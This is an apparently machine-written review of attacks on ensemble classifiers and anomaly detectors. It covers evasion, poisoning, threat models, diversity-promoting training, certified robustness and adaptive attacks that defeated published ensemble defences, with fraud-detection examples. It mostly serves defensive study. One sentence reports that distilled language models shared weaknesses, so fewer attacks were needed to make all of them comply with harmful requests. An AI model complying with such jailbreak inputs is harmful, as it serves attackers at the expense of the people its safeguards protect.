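# Ensemble classifiers and unsupervised anomaly detectors under evasion and poisoning attacks

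## What are ensembles, anomaly detectors, evasion and poisoning?

Banks, antivirus companies and network operators use machine learning to find the few hostile payments, files or connections among many legitimate ones. For much of this work they use ensembles and anomaly detectors. An ensemble is a group of trained models, called members, with a rule that combines their outputs into one decision. An anomaly detector learns from unlabelled data what ordinary records look like and flags any record that differs too much from them. Fraudsters and malware authors adapt to both kinds of model. They can disguise an input so that a trained model misclassifies it (evasion), or corrupt the data from which the next model will learn (poisoning).

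Designers have often used ensembles as a defence. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, cites some work that used them against evasion and other work that used them against poisoning. It adds that combining an ensemble's members badly can make security worse.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier computes a score from the features of a record. For a card payment, the features might be the amount, the hour, the merchant's country and the number of purchases in the past day, and the score can often be read as the probability of fraud. The bank picks a threshold. Payments that score above it raise an alarm and the rest go through. Developers usually build a classifier through supervised learning, in which they fit the model to past records labeled, in this case, "fraud" or "legitimate".

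The bank's choice of threshold determines which mistakes the classifier makes. In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and the classifier sorts all the payments as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of frauds that raise an alarm, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that raise an alarm, 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are raised by frauds, 80 of 200, or 40%. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also raise more alarms on legitimate payments.

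Two measures summarize performance across all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Random scores give a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of frauds in the data, which is 0.01 in the example. The two areas can differ widely when frauds are this rare. Analysts normally compute all of these numbers on data that nobody has altered to fool the model.

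### Ways to build an ensemble

Combining models that all make the same mistakes gains nothing, so every ensemble method needs a way to make its members differ. Bagging varies the training data. As the statistician Leo Breiman describes it in *Arcing classifiers*, bagging draws N cases at random with replacement from a training set of N cases, trains a model on the draw, repeats this, and combines the resulting models by voting or averaging. Because some cases are drawn more than once, each draw contains only about 63% of the distinct cases on average. Bagging helps most with models that change a lot when their training data change slightly, such as decision trees. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to single features ("is the amount above 200?") and gives its answer at the end of the branch.

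A random forest is an ensemble of such trees with a second source of variety, because the training algorithm may choose each question from only a random selection of the features. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) showed that a forest's error depends on how accurate the individual trees are and how strongly their errors correlate. He also reported that forests were more robust to noise than AdaBoost, an early boosting method. That noise was random, so the result is weak evidence of how forests perform against an attacker who searches for an input that most of the trees get wrong.

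Boosting trains its members one after another. AdaBoost gives more weight to the training cases that earlier members misclassified, then combines the members' predictions by weighted vote. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the error left by the trees so far and adds its output to their sum. A late tree in a gradient-boosted ensemble makes only a small correction to the others and, unlike a bagged tree, is not a usable classifier by itself.

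Developers can also combine models of different types, such as a forest, a neural network and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability). The result can then depend on the combining rule. Suppose three models give a payment fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The average is 0.57, so averaging raises an alarm. Under a majority vote, the payment passes because two of the three scores are below the threshold. If the fraudster lowers the first model's score to 0.6, the average falls to 0.47 and the payment passes under averaging too, although the first model's score is still high enough to raise an alarm on its own.

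### Detectors that learn without labels

A supervised classifier needs labelled examples of fraud, and it may miss kinds of fraud that those examples don't include. An anomaly detector needs no labels. It computes an anomaly score for each record, and the operator commonly sets the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the scores on the training data. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of normal records will raise an alarm. The detector treats its training data as normal, so the operator has to assume that most of them are. Contamination is the share of those data that are attacks or anomalies.

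The simplest detector computes the centre of the training data, usually the mean of each feature after rescaling, and scores each record by its distance from that centre. The normal region is a ball, or an ellipsoid if the distance accounts for features that vary together.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the training data vary most. A PCA detector projects a new record onto those directions and measures the residual, which is the part of the record they don't capture. If μ is the mean and the columns of P are the chosen directions, the residual is r = (x − μ) − PPᵀ(x − μ), and the score is its squared length. In a shop where the bill normally rises with the number of items, a large bill for one item leaves a large residual even if neither value is unusual on its own.

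An autoencoder does something similar with a neural network and can capture curved patterns that PCA would miss. Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, describe it as a network trained to output its own input, usually through a middle layer with too few nodes to copy everything. The network therefore learns a compressed version of the regularities in the training data. It reproduces records that share those regularities nearly unchanged and distorts others. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which is the distance between input and output.

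An isolation forest is an ensemble of trees that detects anomalies by how easily random splits isolate a record, rather than by distance or reconstruction. Each tree is built from a small random sample of the data, which is split repeatedly on a random feature at a random value until every record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual records are usually isolated after a few splits, while records in dense regions need many, so a lower average number of splits across the trees gives a higher anomaly score.

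### Evasion and poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the two attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies training data, and evasion happens during deployment, when the model is fixed and the attacker modifies its input. The modified input is called an adversarial example.

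Someone with a stolen card might expect one large purchase to raise an alarm, and so make several smaller ones at hours and in shops that fit the cardholder's habits. This is evasion, and it leaves the model unchanged. If a bank retrains its model every month on payments that no customer disputed, a fraudster who controls some accounts could poison it by sending small, harmless payments through them in the pattern of a later fraud. These payments enter the training data as legitimate, and the next model gives that pattern a lower fraud score.

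Researchers usually write evasion as an optimisation problem. In Biggio and Roli's version, the attacker starts from a record x of true class k and seeks an altered record x′ that maximises the score of the best wrong class minus the score of class k, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, where d measures distance. In two-class fraud detection, this means lowering the fraud score as far as the limit allows. If the model is differentiable, the attacker uses its gradient (the direction in which the score changes fastest) to choose each step. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so attackers use other search methods or attack a smoother substitute model. Some defences hide a model's gradients but leave adversarial examples close by, which is called gradient masking.

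Poisoning involves two nested problems. In the inner problem, the defender trains a model as usual, but on clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses poison points so that the trained model performs as badly as possible on clean data or makes errors on particular records. This takes far more computation than evasion because the attacker has to work out how every change in the poison would affect the trained model.

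Real attackers may not use any of this mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that was an ensemble. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample excludes pages that the detector confidently passed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often evasion succeeds.

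### What a threat model specifies

A claim that a system is robust means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and the resources the attack requires.

Attackers' goals differ mainly in the kind of error they want to cause. An integrity attack aims for false negatives, so that the fraud goes through while everything else works normally. An availability attack aims to disrupt the system, typically through false positives. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants a filter to block a competitor's customers as intruders. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, point out that false alarms can also help a network intruder, because staff may start to ignore a detector that raises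 too many.

An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to measure the worst case. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs or a substitute model, and many cases fall in between. The outputs may be full scores or only decisions, and searching for a successful attack is harder with only decisions. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is few for an online image service but many if every query is an attempted payment. Biggio and Roli doubt that "zero knowledge" ever describes a real attacker. The attacker must at least know what kind of features the detector uses. For example, padding a malicious program with code that never runs achieves nothing against a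 detector that watches programs run.

The substitute model matters because an adversarial example made for one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. An attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute, uses full knowledge of it to craft an adversarial example, and submits that example to the real target. Keeping the target's details secret therefore protects it less than one might expect.

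An attacker's capability is which data they can alter and by how much. For poisoning, it is measured mainly by the fraction of the training data the attacker controls. For evasion, it is measured by the perturbation budget, the d_max above, whose meaning depends on the choice of distance. One common measure caps the change to each feature separately, another caps the straight-line distance, and a third caps the sum of all changes and so favours large alterations to a few features. These measures suit images, where every feature is a pixel. They suit payment records less well, because a buyer can freely choose the hour of purchase but cannot change the age of the account. A feature is mutable if the attacker can change its value, directly or through behaviour, and an attack is feasible if the system would still accept the altered record as valid.

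Barreno and colleagues assign the attacker and defender a cost for every outcome and assume, to simplify the exposition, that whatever hurts one benefits the other. This assumption does not quite fit payments, because wrongly declining a customer costs the bank money but usually earns a thief nothing.

For a given attack budget, evaluators report either robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, or the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wants. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting performance over a range of budgets, because a classifier that is more accurate than another on clean data may be less accurate under attack. These results depend on which attacks the evaluators tried. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a given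 prediction.

Without a certificate, a good result may only reflect a weak attack. Biggio and Roli give the example of a detector for malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov built in 2013 and then tried to evade. Their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files against a nonlinear classifier, and they guessed that the nonlinearity made the model robust. But the strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers evaded nonlinear classifiers by following their gradients, and Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. Unlike the first attempt, the gradient attack was adaptive, meaning that its designers used knowledge of the particular defence it faced.

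### Where the vocabulary came from

Most of these distinctions come from work on spam filtering. Barreno and colleagues published a first taxonomy in 2006 and extended it in 2010. It sorts attacks into eight classes along three axes. An attack is causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it does not; it violates either integrity or availability; and it is either targeted at a particular instance or indiscriminate. In one of their examples of a causative integrity attack, a spammer wants to get "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" past a filter that only counts single words. The spammer first sends an innocent message made of the same words in another order. If the filter trains on that message as legitimate mail, the advertisement will resemble legitimate mail the filter has already seen.

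*Wild Patterns* keeps this scheme, uses the now-common terms poisoning and evasion, and adds a detailed account of the attacker's knowledge. Biggio and Roli trace the subject to 2004, when attacks on linear spam filters appeared, and wrote the paper partly to correct the belief that it began in 2014 with work on images that fool neural networks. They date the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006–2010, including one on an anomaly detector for network traffic. Vassilev and colleagues go back further, to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. They list it under evasion, although it dealt with malicious errors in training examples and is therefore closer to poisoning.

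Biggio and Roli's framework formally covers only supervised learning. Anomaly detectors have had less attention. Mohus and Li reviewed 86 papers on attacks against unsupervised models. They found poisoning attacks on most types of model, but the attacks on autoencoders were mostly adversarial examples. They found few defences apart from differential privacy, a technique for keeping individual training records private.

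## Why might several classifiers be harder to evade than one?

An ensemble might be harder to evade because an attacker facing five classifiers that vote has to fool at least three of them with the same input, which ought to be harder than fooling one. In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) found several researchers who had argued for this idea but no clear theory or evidence to support it. They also found some evidence against it, since an impostor could get past biometric systems that combine several traits by faking only one of them.

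### Spreading weight over more features

The idea is easiest to test on linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the sum reaches a threshold. The average of several linear classifiers is also a linear classifier, and its weight on each feature is the mean of the members' weights. The attacker therefore still faces a single linear model, and if that model is harder to evade than its members, the reason must be its weights, not the number of members.

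Biggio and colleagues built on a 2009 proposal by Kolcz and Teo for spam filters. Each feature in such a filter records whether a certain word occurs in the message, and robustness is the number of words a spammer has to add or disguise to evade the filter. Training gives the largest weights to the most informative words, and spammers can often guess which words those are. Kolcz and Teo suggested keeping the weights as even as possible, so that the spammer would have to change more words.

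Suppose a message has eight features that point to spam, and the filter raises an alarm at a score of 4 or more. If two features have a weight of 3 and the other six have a weight of 1/3, the message scores 8, and the spammer can evade the filter by removing the two heavy features, which lowers the score to 2. If all eight features have a weight of 1, the message also scores 8, but the spammer has to remove five features to bring the score below 4.

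Averaging can even out the weights if some members are trained without the strongest features. Suppose one member has the uneven weights above, while another, trained without the two heavy features, gives each of the other six a weight of 4/3. The averaged weights are 1.5 for each heavy feature and 5/6 for each of the rest. The message still scores 8, and the spammer now has to remove four features. The member without the heavy features would also have required four removals on its own, but the average still uses the two most telling features, which helps accuracy on ordinary mail.

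Kolcz and Teo trained each member of the ensemble on a random subset of the features. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that this is almost the same as the random subspace method, a standard way to build ensembles, and suggested that bagging might have a similar effect. Each bagged member misses some of the training messages, which may reduce the average weight of the features that look strongest on the full set. Biggio and colleagues could not prove this, so they tested both methods on spam filtering and described the results only as "hints" that ensembles could be useful. Spreading weight more evenly across features can also reduce accuracy, because a highly informative feature should have a large weight when nobody is manipulating it.

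The argument assumes that all features are equally easy to change. If they are not, even weights can make evasion easier. Suppose the attacker cannot change the two heavy features in the example, one of which might be the age of an account. With uneven weights, the score can never fall below 6, so the alarm always sounds. With even weights, the attacker can remove five of the other six features and avoid the alarm.

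### What a vote gains if members fail independently

A majority vote does not reduce to a single linear model in this way. Suppose three members vote, each misses a disguised fraud with probability p, and their misses are independent. The vote misses the fraud when at least two members miss it, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. This is lower than p when p is below 50% and higher when p is above 50%. For example, the vote misses 21.6% of frauds if p is 30%, and 97.2% if p is 90%.

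A bank could instead raise an alarm whenever any one of the three members does. A fraud would then pass only if all three missed it, which happens 2.7% of the time if p is 30% and 72.9% of the time if p is 90%. This rule produces more false alarms. If each member wrongly flags 1.2% of legitimate payments, independently of the others, the bank will flag about 3.6% of them.

Attackers who know an undefended neural network commonly fool it at least 90% of the time. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a common gradient attack on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fooled it on 99.9% of 1,000 images. The attack could change each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 brightness levels. That limit has no direct equivalent for payments, but a vote among members this weak would fail more often than a single member, even if their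 failures were independent.

### Why members fail together

An adversarial example made for one classifier can also fool others, so their failures are not independent. Wang and colleagues tested the images they had made for ResNet-50 on other networks. They then made new images by attacking four networks at once, using the average of the networks' predicted probabilities. The table gives the share of images that fooled each network.

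| Network | Images made on ResNet-50 | Images made on the first four networks together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 100.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 99.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4% | 99.5% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% |

An attacker who knew only ResNet-50 would often fail to fool a majority of the first four networks, but one who knew all four would almost always succeed. The four failure rates in the last column (0.6%, 0%, 0.1% and 0.5%) add up to 1.2%, so at least 98.8% of those images fooled all four networks at once, and no voting rule could have classified them correctly.

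The last row shows results for Swin, a network that neither attack used. Swin is a vision transformer, a different type of network from the other four, and images made on four networks fooled it more than twice as often as images made on one. Ensembles are therefore also useful to attackers who rely on substitute models.

These results show that differences in architecture alone give little protection against an attacker with full knowledge. An ensemble needs members whose weaknesses differ, so that a change that fools one leaves most of the others correct.

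### Training members to have different weaknesses

Several research groups have tried to produce such members by adding a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. The term is large when the members resemble one another in some chosen respect. *PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these methods with its own on small image classifiers.

Pang and colleagues proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) in 2019. A classifier for ten kinds of object gives each kind a probability, and ADP adds a loss term that penalises ensemble members for spreading the probability left over for the wrong answers in similar ways. For a picture of a frog, one member might give its leftover probability to "toad" and another to "leaf". ADP also rewards a high-entropy average prediction, meaning one that is spread over several classes. This is meant to keep an attacker who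 pushes one member towards a particular wrong answer from pushing the others the same way. Fraud detection usually has only two classes, so there is only one wrong answer and the members cannot spread their leftover probability differently. Later attacks also defeated ADP on images.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient alignment loss (GAL), also from 2019, penalises members whose input gradients (the directions that gradient attacks follow) are similar. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Alam and colleagues extended this to the networks' internal layers with PARL, which computes how each layer's output responds to the input and penalises similarity between these responses for every pair of members at every layer. They report that PARL resists transfer attacks better than earlier ensembles without losing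 much accuracy on clean images. Increasing the penalty's weight makes the ensemble more robust but less accurate.

DVERGE (2020) uses adversarial examples directly. It slightly alters a picture of a cat, for example, until one member's internal features resemble those it computes for a dog. It then trains the other members to classify the altered picture as a cat. The loss term penalises a member for misclassifying an image designed to mislead another member. DVERGE needs no assumption about gradients, but it can train only on the attacks it generates.

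Gradient diversity can make an ensemble modestly harder to evade. Suppose n members have input gradients of equal length, all at right angles to one another. If an attacker changes the input along the sum of these gradients, each member's loss rises by only 1/√n as much as it would if the attacker had targeted that member alone. To have the same effect on all four members of an ensemble, the attacker needs about twice the budget, measured as straight-line distance. Against a majority vote of three, the attacker needs only √2, or about 1.4, times the budget, because fooling two members is enough. These estimates hold only for small changes, because the gradients may align again further from the original input.

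### Gradient similarity and smoothness

TRS (transferability reduced smooth ensembles), which another group led by Yang proposed in 2021, came with a mathematical analysis of when attacks transfer. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, give an upper bound based on that analysis. Transfer here means that two models, F and G, both classify the original input correctly and both misclassify an adversarial example made for F. The bound is

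P(transfer) ≤ ξ_F / D_F + ξ_G / D_G,

where D_F = m_F − εB_F(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σ_F ε², and D_G has the same form.

Here ξ_F is F's average loss on ordinary data, m_F is the smallest loss that F has for any wrong label, and ε is the perturbation budget. B_F is a limit on the length of F's input gradient. S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients anywhere in the data. σ_F measures how sharply the loss curves and is small for a smooth model. The bound applies only when ε is small enough to keep D_F and D_G above zero.

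Suppose, with invented numbers, that for both models ξ is 0.1, m is 3, εB is 1 and σε² is 0.2. If their gradients can align perfectly (S = 1), the upper bound on transfer is 25%. If S is 0, it falls to about 18%. But if the models with S = 0 are also rougher, so that σε² is 0.6, the bound rises to about 29%, higher than for the smooth models with aligned gradients. Different gradients are therefore not enough by themselves to keep the upper bound low, which is why the TRS loss term penalises both similarity between the members' gradients and large gradients near the training examples. Yang's group also derived a lower bound, which rises as the gradients align. Together the two bounds explain why transfer depends on gradient similarity, but they contain quantities that nobody can measure exactly for a large network.

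The formula treats S and σ as separate quantities, which hides a side effect of smoothness. In the doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) limited each network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. A lower constant made a single network more robust, but it also made adversarial examples transfer more easily between networks, so the ensemble gained less than its members did. The thesis proposes a training method, LOTOS, to counter this. A layer of a neural network amplifies some directions in its input more than others, and LOTOS penalises two members if their corresponding layers strongly amplify the same directions.

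Zimmer and Karame reach a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that rougher (less smooth) models resist transfer attacks better. Taken alone, the σ terms in the bound imply the opposite, since a rougher model has a smaller D and a higher bound. Their argument works only if rougher models also have gradients that differ enough to outweigh this effect, and their measurements support that link. Lowering the learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training) tends to give rougher models. In experiments on two standard image collections, doing so improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising the rate improved robustness by up to 28% against attacks that query the target directly. Tuning an ensemble's members against one kind of attack may therefore make them more vulnerable to the other.

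### Proving that weaknesses do not overlap

A diversity penalty makes shared weaknesses less likely, at least near the training data, but doesn't prove that they are absent. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, looked for such proofs using MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They allowed the attacker to change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range. For a single network trained for robustness, they could certify that no such attack would change its correct answer on 72.7% of the test images.

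They then trained networks to specialise. In the ensemble of ten, each network learned to resist attacks on one digit. The network for the digit 3 had certificates for 84.2% of the 3s but for only 8.5% of all images. Averaging the networks' outputs gave these results for the best ensemble of each size.

| Ensemble | Certified images | Errors on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 72.7% | 5.0% |
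| Two networks | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Five networks | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten networks | 85.6% | 1.5% |

This is the strongest evidence here that an ensemble can beat a single model, because it does not depend on how good the attacks were. But all the networks had the same architecture, so the ensemble of ten was ten times as large as the single network, and its advantage may come partly or wholly from its size rather than from having several members. Going from five members to ten added almost nothing. The certification methods also work only on very small networks so far.

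Jonas and Evans tried other ways to combine the members. One was unanimity, in which the ensemble answers only if all members agree and otherwise rejects the input. An attacker then has to make every member give the same wrong answer. Certifying the average also certifies unanimity, because if the average score favours the correct digit over a wrong one, at least one member must do so too. The unanimous ensemble of ten made errors on 0.1% of unaltered images but rejected 9.7% of them. If a bank sent 9.7% of all payments to human reviewers, most review teams would have far too many to check.

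The method could certify almost no images for majority votes among five members, because it checked each member separately and needed three that were each robust on the image. Training had made only one member robust for any given digit. An uncertified vote could still be safe if no single change to the image fools three members at once, but proving that requires a method that analyses the members together.

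### Choosing a member at random

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each query and uses only that member's answer. Even an attacker who knows every member has to choose an input without knowing which one will classify it. Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, were early proponents of using randomness to hide information about a classifier. In their 2010 paper, Biggio and colleagues conceded that the earlier paper's analysis had relied on an unrealistic model of the attacker and had not settled the question.

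Pinot and colleagues made a more formal case in 2020 by treating evasion as a game between a defender and an attacker who responds to the defender's choice. In their setting, an attacker can exploit any fixed classifier, but a random mixture of classifiers can partly avoid this. The table shows, with invented numbers, how this can happen with two members, A and B, each chosen half the time. The last three columns give each group's contribution to robust accuracy.

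| What the attacker can do within the budget | Share of inputs | A alone | B alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool neither member | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fool B but not A | 20% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Fool A but not B | 10% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Fool either, but not both with one change | 25% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Fool both with one change | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 40% | 57.5% |

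Random choice gains on inputs where the attacker can fool either member but not both at once. It loses on inputs where A alone would have been safe. If 5% of inputs had been of the kind that gains, and the attacker could fool both members on the other 20%, random choice would have scored 47.5%, worse than A alone.

Early tests of randomised ensembles gave good results, but Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that the usual attack was unsuited to them. It followed the gradient of the members' average loss, which can miss an input that fools one member. Their replacement works through the members one by one and keeps a change to the input only if it increases the attacker's expected success. Against this attack, randomised ensembles did worse than single networks trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). In 2023 the same researchers worked out when randomised ensembles can help.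 For two members chosen with equal probability, it follows from the table that the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both at once must exceed the difference between the members' robust accuracies (here, 25% against 10 points).

Even a real gain from randomisation may be lost if an attacker can keep trying. An input that fools one of the two members gets through half the time on the first try, and an attacker who can submit it three times has an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once. Randomisation therefore suits systems that penalise a failed attempt, for example by blocking the card.

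### How many attacks break a whole group of models?

Attack success rates measure one model at a time, and transfer rates measure the effect of a single input. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for several inputs used together against a pool of models. Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct adversarial inputs needed to fool a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models in the pool. A model counts as fooled if at least one of the inputs fools it. All the inputs must be altered versions of the same original, within the same budget.

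With a pool of 20 models and a target of 85%, an attacker must fool 17 models. If one input fools all 17, SAR is 1/20, or 0.05. If every input fools only one model, the attacker needs 17 inputs and SAR is 17/20, or 0.85. If no set of inputs reaches the target, SAR is 1 by definition.

Finding the smallest set of inputs that together fool every model is too hard in practice, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate its size step by step. They search for an input that fools as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The estimate can be too high but never too low. For 17 models, it is guaranteed to be at most 3.8 times the true number if the search at each step is perfect, but a weak attack can push it higher.

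Their first experiment used three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. The models in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting weights. In the middle pool they also differed in how they were trained, for example in the training images they saw. The most diverse pool added convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, to the simpler networks of the other pools. It had a much higher SAR than the other two when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 5% of its range, and it kept its lead when larger changes were allowed. Diversity may not explain the whole difference, because the most diverse pool was also the most accurate (99.2%, against 98.0% and 98.3%). SAR is 1 whenever the attacks miss their target, so models that are individually harder to fool can also raise it.

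The second experiment comes closer to separating the two. The same diverse pool was trained further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher network, a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The number of distinct attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell considerably, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed. This suggests that the models shared more weaknesses after the training, though none had become much weaker individually. The effect also appeared in a pool of eight language models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, where the average number of distinct attacks needed to make all eight comply with a harmful request fell from 5.4 to 4.1. Fraud detectors at different banks could develop shared weaknesses in the same way if they all learned from one vendor's scores, though these experiments did not test that.

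A high SAR means something different for a pool of separate models than for a voting ensemble. An attacker facing 20 banks profits from every bank whose detector fails, and can send a different input to each. When 20 models vote between two classes, the attacker has to fool more than half of them with a single input, so fooling only nine gains nothing.

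## Do ensembles hold up when the attacker knows about them?

An attacker who knows how an ensemble combines its members can search for an input that fools the ensemble as a whole. This search has succeeded in most published tests, even against ensembles that looked robust in their designers' own experiments. The main exceptions are ensembles trained on adversarial examples, and their measured advantage over a single model trained in a similar way is only a few percentage points.

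### Combining weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of three combined defences and measured how much each attack had to distort an image. They defined distortion as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If combining helps, a combined defence should require much more distortion than its strongest component.

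One of the three was feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. It runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter, then flags the image if the three predictions differ too much. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. Xu and colleagues had reported 99.74% accuracy in separating altered images from unaltered ones when the attacker ignored the defence.

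The adaptive attack searched for images that the classifier got wrong in the same way in all three versions. It succeeded on every image tested, with these average distortions on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colour levels alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
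| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination required 23% more distortion than fooling its strongest part. On CIFAR-10 it required 36% less. This is odd because an image that passes the combined check has nearly the same prediction in all three versions, so it should usually fool the version with fewer colours as well. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. Rounding colours removes the gradient, so He and colleagues had to search using a network without the rounding step and keep the images that still worked after rounding. The distortions in the table are therefore upper limits on what a better attacker would need, and the 23% is a rough figure.

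The "specialists+1" ensemble, by Abbasi and Gagné, has one generalist network trained on every class and many specialists each trained on only some. For each digit in MNIST, one specialist is trained on the digits it is most often mistaken for in adversarial examples, and another is trained on the remaining digits. This gives 20 specialists, ten of which can recognise any given digit. If the generalist and all ten specialists that can recognise a digit choose it, the ensemble gives that answer with full confidence. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and the low agreement can serve as a warning.

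To make the ensemble classify a 4 as a 9 with full confidence, an attacker has to fool 11 networks at once. He et al. added up the losses of the relevant networks and minimised the total. This worked on every image, with an average distortion of 2.50, 81% more than for a single undefended network. The square-root estimate in the previous section predicts about 3.3 times the single-network distortion if the 11 networks' gradients are at right angles to one another, but the measured ratio was 1.8. The 81% probably overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the attack on it had to reach a digit chosen at random, whereas the single-network figure of 1.38 matches an attack that could produce any wrong digit. For the 33 images whose target was a digit commonly confused with the original, the average distortion was only 1.86.

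The last combination joined three independently built detectors of adversarial images and flagged an image if any of them did. Gong and colleagues' detector is a classifier trained to tell original images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector does the same using the network's internal layers, and Feinman and colleagues' checks whether an image's final-layer features lie near those of ordinary images. Evading all three on CIFAR-10 raised the required distortion from 0.11 to 0.18. He and colleagues describe this as only slightly more than the strongest detector alone required.

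They also measured how often an image made to evade one detector evaded another. Images made to evade Gong's detector also evaded Feinman's 96% of the time, and images made to evade Metzen's did so 92% of the time. Images made to evade Feinman's detector evaded the other two only about 20% of the time. An attacker who can already evade either of the other detectors therefore needs little extra work to evade Feinman's, while the defender still has to accept any additional false alarms it raises.

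### Published ensembles under stronger attacks

By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence also tried some adaptive attacks on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences from leading machine learning conferences, including three ensembles, and circumvented all of them.

The robust accuracy of ADP, the method from the previous section that spreads members' leftover probability over different wrong answers, fell from 48.4% to 0%. EMPIR, whose members compute at different numerical precisions and then vote, fell to 1.5%. A vote has no useful gradient because a small change to an input usually changes no votes. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) explains that Tramèr's group instead attacked the sum of the members' logits (the raw class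 scores, before conversion to probabilities), which does have a gradient, and the resulting images also fooled the vote.

The remaining ensemble used error-correcting output codes. Each class has a codeword made of bits, and each member predicts one bit. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted string. If every two codewords differ in at least five places, the ensemble still picks the right class when any two members are wrong. This protects against scattered errors, but an attacker with full knowledge can look for a single change to the input that flips several bits at once. Robust accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%.

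Tramèr and colleagues found signs of gradient masking in these defences and of attacks that had stopped too early. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) show how much stopping early can matter. They attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and moves the image back whenever it exceeds the budget, here a change of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel.

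| Model, without adversarial training | Robust accuracy after 20 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 9% | 4% |
| Average of two networks | 38% | 2% |

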